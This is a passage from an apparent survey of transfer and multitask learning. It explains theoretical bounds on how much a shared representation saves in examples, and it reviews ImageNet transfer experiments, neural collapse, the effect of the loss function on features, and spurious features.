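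Caruana tested whether extra outputs help only through side effects, such as adding noise to the training. He shuffled the extra labels among the examples, which keeps their overall distribution but destroys their relation to the inputs. The benefit disappeared on each problem he tried, so it must have come from the information in the labels.

He also looked at whether related tasks end up using the same features. One network learned 120 functions of the form "if A is above ½, output B, otherwise output C", built from six variables. The more variables two functions had in common, the more the network used the same hidden units for both, although its training included no information about which functions were related. This supports the idea that shared factors lead to shared features, at least for functions built to have shared parts.

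Joint training does not always produce sharing, though. In one contrived case, Caruana paired two tasks so that training strongly favored one solution to the first task but favored neither of two solutions to the second. The network usually learned the solution to the second task that the first did not share. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) finds that pre-training on many tasks produces representations shared across them, but that fine-tuning on certain "divergent" tasks can fail to use these representations. Some models fine-tuned on several tasks at once did worse than the best model fine-tuned on just one of those tasks.

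### How many examples a shared representation saves

Caruana mostly wanted to improve tasks that the network learned together, but a theory of transfer has to cover tasks that arrive later. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011, first published in 2000), Baxter assumed that a learner meets tasks drawn at random from an "environment" of related ones, such as recognising different faces. A network with W adjustable weights computes k features, which all the tasks share.

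With T source tasks, Baxter's bound on the number of examples needed per task is of order k + W/T. The W term, for learning the features, is divided among the tasks, while the k term, for learning a classifier, applies to each task in full. If W = 10,000 and k = 10, then ignoring constant factors, one task alone needs about 10,010 examples, and each of 100 tasks needs about 110. Once the features are learned, a new task needs about 10.

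The guarantee for new tasks requires a number of source tasks of order W, which is 10,000 in this example and would be billions for a large modern network. This is an upper bound, so fewer tasks may well be enough, but the guarantee would not apply. The guarantee also concerns only the average error across tasks. If the features allow an average error of 2%, as many as one task in five could still have an error of 10%.

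Two papers from 2020 gave sharper results by assuming that the source tasks cover the shared features. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, treat the case where both the features and the classifiers are linear. The error on the target task, beyond what the best possible predictor would make, is at most of order

σ² (dk/(nT) + k/m)

Here d is the number of input values, k the number of shared features, T the number of source tasks, n the number of examples per source task, m the number of target examples, and σ² the variance of the noise in the labels. The term dk/(nT) reflects the error from learning the features. A linear map from d inputs to k features has dk entries, and all nT source examples help to estimate them. The term k/m reflects the error from fitting k classifier weights to the target examples. Learning the target from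 scratch means fitting d weights, with error of order σ²d/m.

With d = 1,000, k = 10, T = 100, n = 1,000 and m = 100, and in units of σ², the arithmetic is:

- with shared features: 10,000/100,000 + 10/100 = 0.2
- from scratch: 1,000/100 = 10

Transfer reduces the bound fifty-fold. To reach 0.2 from scratch would take about 5,000 target examples instead of 100.

This calculation shows how the formula scales, but the theorem does not strictly apply to it, because it requires n to be much larger than d and here they are equal. Raising n to 10,000 lowers the total to 0.11. The full statement also includes unspecified constants and multiplies the term for the features by a logarithm, which is about 9 in the simplest case and raises the total from 0.11 to about 0.19. The main comparison still holds, because the target examples have to determine 10 numbers instead of 1,000.

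An earlier bound by Maurer and colleagues shrank only as the number of tasks grew, no matter how many examples each task had. They also showed that no better bound is possible if one assumes only that the tasks are random draws from some distribution. The newer results avoid this limit because they rest on stronger assumptions about how the source tasks relate to the target.

Du and colleagues point out that a single label with many classes can stand in for many tasks. ImageNet's thousand classes amount to a thousand yes-or-no questions about the same photographs. Extra classes do not bring extra photographs, so the factor T drops out of the formula, but together the classes can still cover the shared features. The theory therefore gives some reason to hope that features learned from one label will serve others, provided that the label is rich enough.

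Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extended the analysis to nonlinear features, including deep networks. Write C_φ for the complexity of the set of possible representations (roughly, how many numbers are needed to pick one out) and C_γ for that of the possible classifiers. Their bound on the extra error is of order

(1/ν) √((C_φ + T·C_γ)/(nT)) + √(C_γ/m)

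compared with √((C_φ + C_γ)/m) from scratch. When source data are plentiful, the target examples only have to pay for the classifier. The quantity ν measures the diversity of the source tasks.

The result assumes that a shared representation exists, that the network can express it, that all the tasks have the same distribution of inputs, and that training finds the best fit to the source data. The existence of a shared representation is the argument's central premise, so the theorem cannot be evidence for it. The theorem establishes how much data a shared representation saves when one exists.

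### Task diversity

Source tasks are diverse when together they use every shared feature. For linear classifiers with weights γ₁, …, γ_T, one for each of the T source tasks, ν is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the average of the k × k matrices γₜγₜᵀ. This eigenvalue is roughly how strongly the tasks use the direction in feature space that they use least.

Suppose there are two features and 100 tasks, each of which uses one feature with a weight of 1. If 50 tasks use one feature and 50 use the other, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.5. If the split is 99 to 1, it is 0.01, and the part of the bound that covers learning the features is 50 times larger. That part falls with the square root of the number of source examples, so making up the difference takes 2,500 times as many examples. If all 100 tasks use the same feature, the eigenvalue is zero and the bound is infinite.

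*The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (2026) proves that the smallest nonzero eigenvalue governs how fast one can learn the shared features in several standard settings. Its proofs include lower bounds as well as upper ones, so the slowdown from a small eigenvalue is not just an artifact of loose upper bounds. Where an eigenvalue is zero, no amount of data helps. *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026) states that "a shared direction that no training task uses cannot be learned", and adds that training does not constrain the features in regions that contain no training inputs. Du and colleagues deal with this second problem by assuming that the source inputs vary in every direction in which the target inputs do.

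*Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data* (2026) restates diversity without reference to linear classifiers, as the requirement that any features that nearly fit the source tasks also nearly fit the target. In the four-factor example, features that contain only a and b fit the label (a, b) perfectly but are useless for c, so that label is not diverse enough for c. Adding the label (b, c) excludes those features, but adding a thousand labels that depend only on a and b would not, because diversity depends on which factors the labels involve.

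Nobody has a list of the shared factors for photographs, so nobody can calculate ν for ImageNet and a set of medical scans before trying the transfer. Diversity is more useful for explaining why transfer succeeded or failed than for predicting whether it will succeed, and researchers have mostly had to measure transfer directly.

### When one source task overlaps with the target only in part

The bounds from 2020 assume that the source tasks cover everything the target needs. In *Features are fate*, Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024) worked out what happens when a single source task matches the target imperfectly. Their network has several layers, all linear. The inputs follow the same normal distribution in both tasks, and source data are unlimited. Each task's correct output is a weighted sum of the d input values. The weights form a vector of length 1, and the angle θ between the source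 and target vectors measures how much the tasks differ.

When training starts from very small weights, the network's features all align with the source vector, so it learns only one independent feature despite having room for d. A new classifier fitted on top of this frozen feature can't reduce the error on the target below sin²θ, the share of the target that lies outside the source direction. Training from scratch doesn't have this limit, but it needs more data.

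The table applies their formulas to noise-free labels and d = 1,000, treating d as large. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.

| Method | 100 target examples | 900 target examples |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Frozen features, θ = 30° | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuned, θ = 30° | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Frozen features, θ = 75° | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuned, θ = 75° | 1.33 | 0.15 |

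At 30°, frozen features beat training from scratch until there are 750 target examples, because the crossover comes when m/d, the ratio of target examples to input values, reaches cos²θ, which is 0.75 here. Fine-tuning helps when the angle is below 60° (cos θ above ½) and there are fewer target examples than input values. At wider angles it does harm, because the network starts from the wrong function and there are too few target examples to correct it. Once there are more examples than input values, the data determine the answer, so the starting point no longer matters.

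Noisy labels make transfer more useful, but they can also exaggerate its benefit. When m is close to d, unregularised training from scratch overfits the noise so severely that even features at right angles to the target appear to help. Tahir and colleagues removed this effect in simulations by regularising the network trained from scratch. A fair test of transfer therefore needs a well-tuned network trained from scratch as its baseline.

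They also proved that standard measures of distance between the source and target datasets do not necessarily predict how well transfer works. Transfer depends instead on the overlap between the target function and the features the network learned.

A linear network is a drastic simplification, so Tahir and colleagues repeated the frozen-feature experiment with a network of rectified linear units. The target function was a sum of 100 such units, and the source function left some of them out. The results were much the same. The trained network kept roughly the features the source function used, and frozen features did worse than training from scratch once there were enough target examples. But the two functions shared units by construction, and the network had only one hidden layer.

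A last set of simulations varied how much the features changed during source training. Features that barely moved from their random starting values were unlikely to beat training from scratch, while features that adapted fully to the source task could make transfer harmful. Intermediate adaptation eliminated the harm.

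## Transfer experiments with supervised image networks, 2013 to 2021

Starting in 2013, researchers directly tested whether features learned from ImageNet's labels work on other tasks. For most of the following decade, these features were the standard starting point in computer vision. People who need a general-purpose image encoder now usually use one trained without hand-made labels, such as DINOv3, or one trained on captions, such as CLIP.

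### ImageNet features against hand-designed ones

Before AlexNet, most image recognition systems fed hand-designed features, such as counts of the edge directions in each patch of an image, to a trained classifier. AlexNet beat these systems on ImageNet, but many other tasks had only a few dozen labelled images per class, and a network that large would overfit them badly.

In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) tested whether one network could serve many image-recognition tasks. They trained a copy of AlexNet on ImageNet, froze it and trained linear classifiers on the outputs of its late hidden layers. On Caltech-101, a set of pictures of 101 kinds of object, they reached 86.9% accuracy with 30 training pictures per class. The best earlier method, which combined five hand-designed features, had reached 84.3%. With one training picture per class, the frozen features still gave 33%.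 The features also beat the best earlier results on bird species (58.8% against 56.8%) and on 397 kinds of scene (40.9% against 38.0%), even though ImageNet's labels name objects, not scenes.

The network's features had their largest advantage over hand-designed ones when the training and test images came from different cameras. Donahue and colleagues trained a classifier on product photographs from Amazon and tested it on webcam pictures of the same kinds of object. The classifier was right 52% of the time with the network's features and 11% of the time with SURF, a popular hand-designed feature.

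These comparisons don't separate the effect of the network's design from the effect of training on ImageNet, which the rival methods lacked. But when Donahue and colleagues gave the same network random weights, its features did only about as well on Caltech-101 as traditional hand-designed ones, so training on ImageNet must account for most of the network's advantage on that dataset.

In *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014), Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues ran a similar test with OverFeat, another network trained on ImageNet. They fitted a linear classifier to 4,096 numbers from a late layer. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except for Pascal VOC. Its score is mean average precision, a number out of 100 that is high when a classifier ranks pictures containing an object above those without it.

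| Target task | Best method without a deep network | OverFeat features | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (Pascal VOC 2007) | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| Indoor scenes | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| Bird species | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| Flower species | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |

The plain features beat the rival methods only on Pascal VOC, whose 20 classes ImageNet more or less includes. On the other three tasks they needed augmentation, which here meant adding cropped and rotated copies of the training pictures and rescaling the features. But the best rival methods on those tasks also used extra data or processing. The one for birds used annotations of the birds' parts, the one for flowers first cut the flower out of its background, and the one for indoor scenes took weeks to select and train its part detectors.

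### Copying a network one layer at a time

The first layer of an image network looks much the same whatever the task, with units that respond to edges at particular angles and to blobs of colour. The last layer has one unit for each class in the training set, so it is specific to that set. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured where features change from general to specific.

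In 2014, Yosinski and colleagues split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. The halves were similar because ImageNet has clusters of related classes. Of its 13 kinds of cat, for example, each half would get six or seven on average.

They then copied the first n layers of the network trained on A, froze them, added new layers with random weights on top and trained those on B. If the resulting network was as accurate as the original B network, the copied features were general enough for B. They did this for every n from 1 to 7, in both directions and for four random splits. Each network took nine and a half days to train on a graphics processor.

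Cutting the network could itself reduce accuracy, so the experiment included a control in which the copied layers came from the network already trained on B. These features cannot be too specialised for another task, because the task is still B. They also cannot lack information, because putting back the original upper layers would restore the original accuracy of 62.5%.

The control networks still lost accuracy when the boundary between frozen and retrained layers fell in the middle of the network. Yosinski and colleagues attribute this to co-adaptation, in which features in neighbouring layers come to depend on each other during joint training. With the lower layers frozen, gradient descent could not relearn upper layers that worked with them.

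| Layers copied and frozen | Copied from the same task | Copied from the other half | Main cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | no loss | almost no loss | |
| 3 | some loss | slight loss | broken co-adaptation |
| 4 or 5 | largest loss | clear loss | broken co-adaptation |
| 6 or 7 | almost no loss | clear loss, 8 points at layer 7 | specialised features |

A poor transfer score from a middle layer may therefore be due to a training problem rather than a lack of general features. This problem matters less for a linear probe, which has no hidden layers to relearn.

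When Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers change too, the networks did better than those trained on B alone. The gain averaged 1.6 percentage points over all seven cuts and 2.1 points when they copied at least five layers. Control networks with the same total training did not improve in this way, so longer training does not explain the gain. The gain is surprising because people usually used transfer when they had few target photographs, and here there were 645,000. What the network learned from the other half's photographs seems to have survived a full second round of training.

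"How transferable are features in deep neural networks?" (2014) also tested transfer between more distant tasks, with 551 classes of man-made things in one half of the data and 449 classes of natural things in the other. The drop in accuracy at layer 7 rose from 8 points with the random split to 25 points. Features from the distant task were still better than random ones. With random weights in the first three layers or more, accuracy was close to chance.

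Random features did much better in Donahue and colleagues' control, and in Alain and Bengio's test on digits, than in Yosinski and colleagues' experiments. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that random features looked better in earlier work because the trained networks used for comparison had overfitted small datasets. They also warn that their own random networks might have done better with other settings.

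Transfer can work better in one direction than the other, as the theory allows. Fayek, Cavedon and Wu (2018), in *On the Transferability of Representations in Neural Networks Between Datasets and Tasks*, repeated the layer-by-layer method with small photographs of objects and street-view pictures of house numbers. Features learned from objects worked better for classifying house numbers than features learned from house numbers did for classifying objects, even though the house-number network had about 13 times as many training pictures. A network can learn to tell ten digits apart without computing many of the features that distinguish objects such as frogs and lorries.

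Transfer may not help even when tasks are closely related. In *Inter- and Intra-domain Knowledge Transfer for Related Tasks in Deep Character Recognition*, Kooverjee, James and van Zyl (2020) trained networks on handwritten digits and reused them for letters. Frozen features did poorly, and fine-tuned networks performed slightly worse than networks trained from scratch.

### Which properties of ImageNet matter

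Many researchers assumed that ImageNet features transferred well because the dataset had many photographs, many classes or fine distinctions between breeds of dog. In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) changed these one at a time, retrained AlexNet on each version of the dataset and fine-tuned it on other tasks. The table gives mean average precision for detecting objects in Pascal VOC and accuracy for recognising scenes.

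| Pre-training | Object detection | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| All of ImageNet | 58.3 | 52.2 |
| Half the photographs of every class | 57.0 | 49.7 |
| All photographs of half the classes | 57.1 | 50.6 |
| All photographs, 127 broad classes | 55.5 | 48.7 |
| ImageNet without Pascal VOC's classes | 57.8 | |
| Places, a set of scene photographs | 53.8 | |

Replacing 1,000 labels with 127 broader ones kept about 84% of the transfer benefit for detection and 79% for scenes. For recognising people's actions, a version with 486 classes did slightly better than the full set. These results would be expected if the finer labels mostly depend on visual factors that the broad ones already require. In terms of task diversity, the finer labels would then add examples of directions that the other labels already cover.

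In the row without Pascal VOC's classes, the network was trained without labels for any of the 20 kinds of object it later had to detect, yet the score fell by only half a point. Overlap between the training labels and the detection classes therefore can't explain the transfer.

Huh and colleagues also tested whether a network trained on the broad labels could distinguish the finer classes. They classified each picture by its nearest neighbours in feature space, and accuracy was only about 15% lower than for a network trained on the fine labels. A network could therefore learn some of the difference between macaques and other monkeys from labels that did not separate them. Real networks evidently keep more than the source label requires, unlike the features assumed in the previous section's four-factor example.

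Training on more classes did not always help. Huh and colleagues divided ImageNet into living things and mostly inanimate ones, trained one network on each half and another on everything, then retrained only the last layer of the full network for each half. The full network did worse than the specialised ones. It did better than them when the division was random, so that similar classes such as poodles and huskies could fall in different halves. When they trained all the layers for much longer, training on living things helped with the inanimate classes, but not the other way round. They suggest this is because photographs of clothes and buildings often contain people, while photographs of animals seldom contain objects such as fire trucks.

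All these results come from AlexNet. Huh and colleagues also admit that their target tasks may be too similar to ImageNet to test generality well. At the time, no method without hand-made labels had beaten ImageNet features on such tasks. Even training on 100 million Flickr photographs with their users' tags had given no substantial improvement.

### Which vision tasks help each other

Besides naming what it sees, a robot may need to estimate the depth of each point in a scene or the direction each surface faces (its surface normal). *Taskonomy* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2018) measured transfer among 26 tasks, from finding edges to classifying scenes.

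They collected four million pictures of the insides of about 600 buildings, with an answer for every task on every picture, so that differences between datasets could not affect the comparison. For the main experiments they used 120,000 training pictures from this collection. The procedure had four steps:

1. Train a separate network for each task, all with the same encoder design.
2. Freeze each encoder and train a small network to read every other task's answers from its features, using at most 16,000 pictures.
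3. For each target task, compare the sources in pairs by counting the test pictures on which one beat the other, and turn the counts into a ranking. This avoids comparing errors measured in different units.
4. Given a limit on how many tasks may have a full set of labels, calculate which ones to choose as sources for the rest.

They trained about 3,000 of the small networks, which took 47,886 hours of graphics-processor time, or more than five years on a single processor.

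The tasks fell into groups according to which other tasks they helped. One group involved the flat image, such as finding edges, and another involved three-dimensional shape. Semantic tasks, such as classifying objects and scenes, were separate from both. Some results were counterintuitive. For example, transfer worked better from surface normals to depth than from depth to normals, even though normals are derivatives of depth. With well-chosen source tasks, Zamir and colleagues could solve ten tasks nearly as well as by training on each separately, using about a third of the labels.

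The chosen source networks also beat ImageNet features on tasks left out of the planning. This comparison favours them somewhat, because they had been trained on the same kind of indoor pictures as the targets. But when Zamir and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on ImageNet and on Places, the accuracy ranking largely matched the one predicted from the indoor pictures (rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.86).

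A single network may contain features suited to several of these groups, in different layers. In *Duality Diagram Similarity*, Dwivedi, Huang and colleagues (2020) compared the layers of an ImageNet-trained ResNet with Zamir and colleagues' networks. The ResNet's early layers were most similar to the networks for two-dimensional tasks, later layers to those for three-dimensional shape, and the last layers to those for semantic tasks. Transfer experiments on other datasets gave consistent results, so someone who predicts depth from a classifier's last layer will underestimate what the classifier computes.

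### Whether better classifiers have better features

*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) tested the widespread assumption that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy transfer better. It compared 16 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 target datasets. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and transfer accuracy, averaged over the targets, was 0.99 for frozen features and 0.96 after fine-tuning.

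Part of the link between ImageNet accuracy and transfer results comes from the networks' design rather than their features. When Kornblith and colleagues trained the same designs from scratch on each target dataset, ImageNet accuracy still correlated with the results (0.55 overall and 0.86 on the larger datasets).

The near-perfect correlation for frozen features also depended on training every network in the same way. With the versions that developers had released, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. Kornblith and colleagues traced the difference to four training choices, including dropout and label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully certain. These choices changed each network's ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but their combined effect on transfer from frozen features was about as large as the gap between the best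 and worst of the 16 networks. The effect comes from how the training loss shapes the last layers. So two networks that classify ImageNet equally well can have features that differ greatly in how useful they are for other tasks. Networks trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels often transfer better despite lower ImageNet accuracy. ImageNet accuracy also predicts transfer less well for pictures that do not come from the web.

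Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 combinations of network and dataset, but on two datasets the gain was very small. The best network identified makes and models of car with 93.3% accuracy after pre-training and 92.7% without it. For types of aircraft, the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%. ImageNet has more photographs of cars than the car dataset does, but it sorts them into only 10 classes, compared with 196 in the car dataset. Kornblith and colleagues concluded that "ImageNet features are less general than previously suggested".

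Huh and colleagues' result on macaques seems to conflict with this finding, but the two studies used different baselines. A network trained on broad labels can retain useful information about finer classes, while a few thousand finely labelled pictures can still be enough to learn those classes without pre-training. On aircraft, training from scratch matched fine-tuning with only 1,600 pictures. Pre-training did save time, since fine-tuned networks across the datasets approached their best accuracy in about a seventeenth of the steps needed when training from scratch.

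### Training detectors from scratch for longer

Pre-training had seemed most necessary in object detection, where a system must draw a box around each object as well as name it. He, Girshick and Dollár questioned this in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018), using COCO, a set of 118,000 training photographs with about seven marked objects in each. They trained the same detector from ImageNet weights and from random ones. They trained for longer and changed how they normalised activations, because the usual method works badly with the small batches that detectors need.

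After 180,000 steps, a typical length for fine-tuning, the pre-trained detector was well ahead, with an average precision of 40.3 against 36.8. After 540,000 steps the two were level, at 41.1 and 41.3. A much larger detector gave a similar result, with 50.3 after pre-training and 50.9 without it. He and colleagues then reduced the number of COCO photographs, choosing the training settings to suit the pre-trained detector:

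| COCO training photographs | From scratch | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

Tuning the settings for the detector trained from scratch on 1,000 photographs raised its score only to 5.4. Pre-training also gave a higher score on Pascal VOC (82.7 against 77.6), which has about 15,000 training photographs but fewer categories and fewer objects per photograph.

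ImageNet features are still useful for detection, because a detector that starts from random weights needs extra training to learn edges, textures and shapes. The image sizes and numbers of passes through the data reported by He and colleagues imply that pre-training plus fine-tuning processes about 9.5 trillion pixels, and the long run from scratch about 9.1 trillion. The detector could learn the features it gets from ImageNet from COCO instead, provided it had enough marked objects. Because the study compared fine-tuned networks rather than frozen features, its results do not measure how much a simple classifier could have extracted from the ImageNet features alone.

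Still, the experiment shows that high accuracy after fine-tuning on a large dataset is weak evidence of general features. Yosinski and colleagues did find a lasting gain with a large target dataset, but their source and target tasks were both classification, and each used half of the same image collection.

Pre-training on a larger dataset than ImageNet might have helped detection more. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022) calls the evidence on detection mixed, and cites an experiment in which pre-training on 300 million photographs gave significantly better COCO results than pre-training on ImageNet. Kaiming He and colleagues were less impressed by such gains, noting that a dataset 3,000 times the size of ImageNet had improved results by only about 1.5 points.

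ImageNet pre-training helped least on tasks that required precise positions. When He and colleagues counted a box as correct only if it closely matched the true one, the detector trained from scratch scored about one point higher than the pre-trained one. In locating people's joints, the model trained from scratch caught up with the pre-trained one without any extra training. An ImageNet label names an object in the photograph but does not give its position, which He and colleagues suspect limits how much a detector can learn from such labels.

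## What training on labels leaves out, 2017 to 2026

A label contains few bits of information, so it gives a network only a weak reward for learning most features. Song, Stewart and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limits of Learning Representations with Label-Based Supervision*, expressed this as a formula. They treated a network as learning features one at a time, and measured the training signal for feature number k by how much it adds to what the earlier features already reveal about the label y:

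signal(fₖ) = I(y; fₖ | f₁, …, fₖ₋₁)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The features' signals add up to at most the entropy of the label, which is about 10 bits for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its last hidden layer, so the average signal is at most 0.005 bits per feature, no matter how many photographs there are. Song and colleagues called this "feature competition", because a feature that predicts the label well leaves little for the others to add.

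They tested the idea on pictures of two handwritten digits side by side. A network learned to name the left digit, and a linear probe then tried to name the right digit from the same features. In some versions the right digit often matched the left one, so it also helped to predict the label. They also replaced the left digit with noise in some pictures, and the more often they did this, the more the network learned about the right digit. Across all versions, the calculated signal correlated with the probe's accuracy at 0.92.

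In the hardest version, the two digits were unrelated. The table shows how accurately the probe identified the right digit before and after each kind of training.

| Training method | Random weights | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the left digit | 84.3% | 67.9% |
| Autoencoder | 82.2% | 90.0% |
| Generative adversarial network | 82.3% | 90.4% |
| Wasserstein version of the same | 85.0% | 91.4% |

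On images containing two digits, training a network to label the left digit made its features worse than random ones for recognizing the right digit. Training an autoencoder improved the features because it had to reconstruct both digits. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The researchers probed the discriminator's features. Its label, real or generated, is only one bit, but the generator keeps removing the differences that the discriminator detects, so new features keep becoming useful. If the generator stops improving fast enough, features start competing with each other again.

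A weak signal slows learning but doesn't always prevent it, and the formula can understate a feature's value. If the label is a XOR b, whichever of a and b the network learns first has a signal of zero, yet networks do learn XOR. The two-digit test is also an extreme case, because the network could ignore half of every picture.

### Neural collapse

Training usually continues after a network classifies every training example correctly, because the loss still falls as the network becomes more certain. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three designs on seven image datasets and examined this late phase. They found four changes in the last hidden layer and the classifier, which they called neural collapse:

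1. The features of all training examples in a class converge to the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1), so three classes form a triangle and a thousand are almost at right angles to one another.
3. The classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
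4. The classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on new pictures improved during this phase, and listed better interpretability among the benefits. A fully collapsed layer is easy to interpret because the features of a training picture indicate only its class. For the same reason, those features are nearly useless for other tasks. With ten classes, φ(x) takes only ten values on the training pictures, and a linear probe cannot distinguish two pictures with the same value.

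*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 showed collapse on its training pictures but not on new ones. It also describes several settings in which more collapse on the training data went with worse accuracy, both on new pictures from the same source and on transfer tasks.

*Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows that ImageNet classifiers trained in the usual way are still far from full collapse. It compares ResNet-50 networks trained with nine different losses, extending the earlier finding that label smoothing and dropout reduce transfer. It measures class separation as one minus the ratio of the average distance between pictures of the same class to the average distance between any two pictures, which equals 1 under full collapse.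 The table gives five of the losses, with accuracies in per cent.

| Training loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Car models, linear probe | Pet breeds, linear probe | Car models, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy (standard) | 77.0 | 0.35 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 91.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.42 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 91.2 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.43 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 91.8 |
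| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 91.3 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 91.4 |

With the standard loss, two pictures of the same class are still about 65% as far apart as two pictures chosen at random. The other losses reduce this variation within classes, which also reduces the information a probe needs for new classes. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average probe accuracy was −0.93.

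Higher ImageNet accuracy did not itself cause the loss of transfer. Raising the cosine loss's temperature setting from 0.05 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 and the probe's accuracy on car models fell from 39% to 26%.

Accuracy fell much less on pet breeds than on car models, probably because 25 of the 37 breeds in that dataset are also ImageNet classes. Kornblith and colleagues describe highly separated features as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training pictures. The damage was confined to roughly the last third of the network. Fine-tuning changes those layers a great deal, which explains why it almost eliminated the differences on car models.

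### When the target is part of the training data

Car models are a new task for an ImageNet classifier, so some loss of information is unsurprising. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, argue that a network can miss features even for a task that was part of its pre-training. They consider a mixture of several data distributions:

P_mix = λ₁P₁ + λ₂P₂ + … + λₙPₙ

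Yang and colleagues constructed an example in which a network that learns its features φ from a mixture of distributions does worse on one component, Pᵢ, than a network trained directly on Pᵢ. After learning φ, the first network fits only a linear classifier γ to Pᵢ. Every component has a positive weight λ in the mixture, and both networks have unlimited training data.

The example has two possible features, φ₁ and φ₂, and four kinds of input. The table shows how often each kind occurs in the four components. For the mixture, it uses illustrative weights of 35%, 15%, 30% and 20%.

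| (φ₁, φ₂) | Label | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ | P₄ | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | + | ½ | 0 | ¼ | ¼ | 0.300 |
| (−1, 0) | + | 0 | ½ | ¼ | ¼ | 0.200 |
| (0, 1) | − | ¼ | ¼ | ½ | 0 | 0.275 |
| (0, −1) | − | ¼ | ¼ | 0 | ½ | 0.225 |

No linear classifier gets all four kinds right, for the same reason that none can compute XOR. The best one gives up the rarest kind, here (−1, 0), and answers "+" whenever φ₁ is above ½. It is right 80% of the time and does not need φ₂. If training favours solutions with few features, the network keeps φ₁ and drops φ₂. The accuracy on each component is then as follows:

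| Component | Classifier trained on the mixture | Linear probe on φ₁ | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| P₂ | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| P₃ | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| P₄ | 75% | 75% | 100% |

The probe restores full accuracy on P₂, because it can move the threshold to −½ and reverse the answer. In P₃, φ₁ is 0 for the negative half of the examples, and the positive half splits evenly between 1 and −1. A single threshold can separate 0 from 1 or from −1, but not from both, so the probe gets ½ + ¼ = 75% right. More examples from P₃ would not help. With other mixture weights, the rarest kind could be (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the network would then keep φ₂ and lose accuracy on P₁ and P₂ instead.

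The argument holds only if the network makes errors on the mixture. The error on the mixture is the weighted average of the errors on the components, so a network with no errors on the mixture has none on any component. Yang and colleagues accept this but reply that networks trained on varied data make errors in practice. Their reply is reasonable, since even the best classifiers in the table of losses misclassified 22% of new ImageNet pictures.

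The bias towards few features matters as much. The rule "answer + when φ₁ + 0.1φ₂ is above ½" gives the same answers on all four kinds of input. A network that used it would keep both features, and linear probes would reach 100% on every component. So the features disappear only if training removes those that do not reduce the error. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that gradient descent with large steps does this, though they call their summary of that work an oversimplification.

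The assumption that later learning is linear is the easiest to doubt. In this example φ₁ alone determines the label, which is "+" exactly when φ₁² = 1. A probe with a small hidden layer could therefore reach 100% on all four components, so the network has kept the information. Yang and colleagues extend the result to fine-tuning by assuming that it moves the weights w only slightly from their pre-trained values v:

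f(x; w) ≈ f(x; v) + Σⱼ (∂f/∂wⱼ)(wⱼ − vⱼ)

Under this approximation, fine-tuning fits a linear classifier whose fixed features are the derivatives ∂f/∂wⱼ. Each weight in the network supplies one feature, so there are far more than the last layer provides. The approximation fails when the weights move far, as it probably did on the car models, where fine-tuning brought networks with probe accuracies of 15% and 60% to the same accuracy, 91%. The argument is strongest for frozen features and for fine-tuning on few examples.

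### Spurious features and joined networks

A spurious feature, such as the water behind Hanada's hippos, predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. Such features can prevent a network from learning others, because once an easy feature has removed most of the error, little gradient remains for learning anything else. Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation.

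Yang and colleagues take their measurements of the damage from Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, who trained networks on pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a second image. The label described the second image, but the digit agreed with the label 99% of the time. The researchers then refitted only the last layer on balanced data, where the digit did not help predict the label. When the second image showed clothing, accuracy reached 94%, compared with 97% for a network trained on balanced data from the start. When the second image was a small photograph, accuracy was 81%, compared with 90%.

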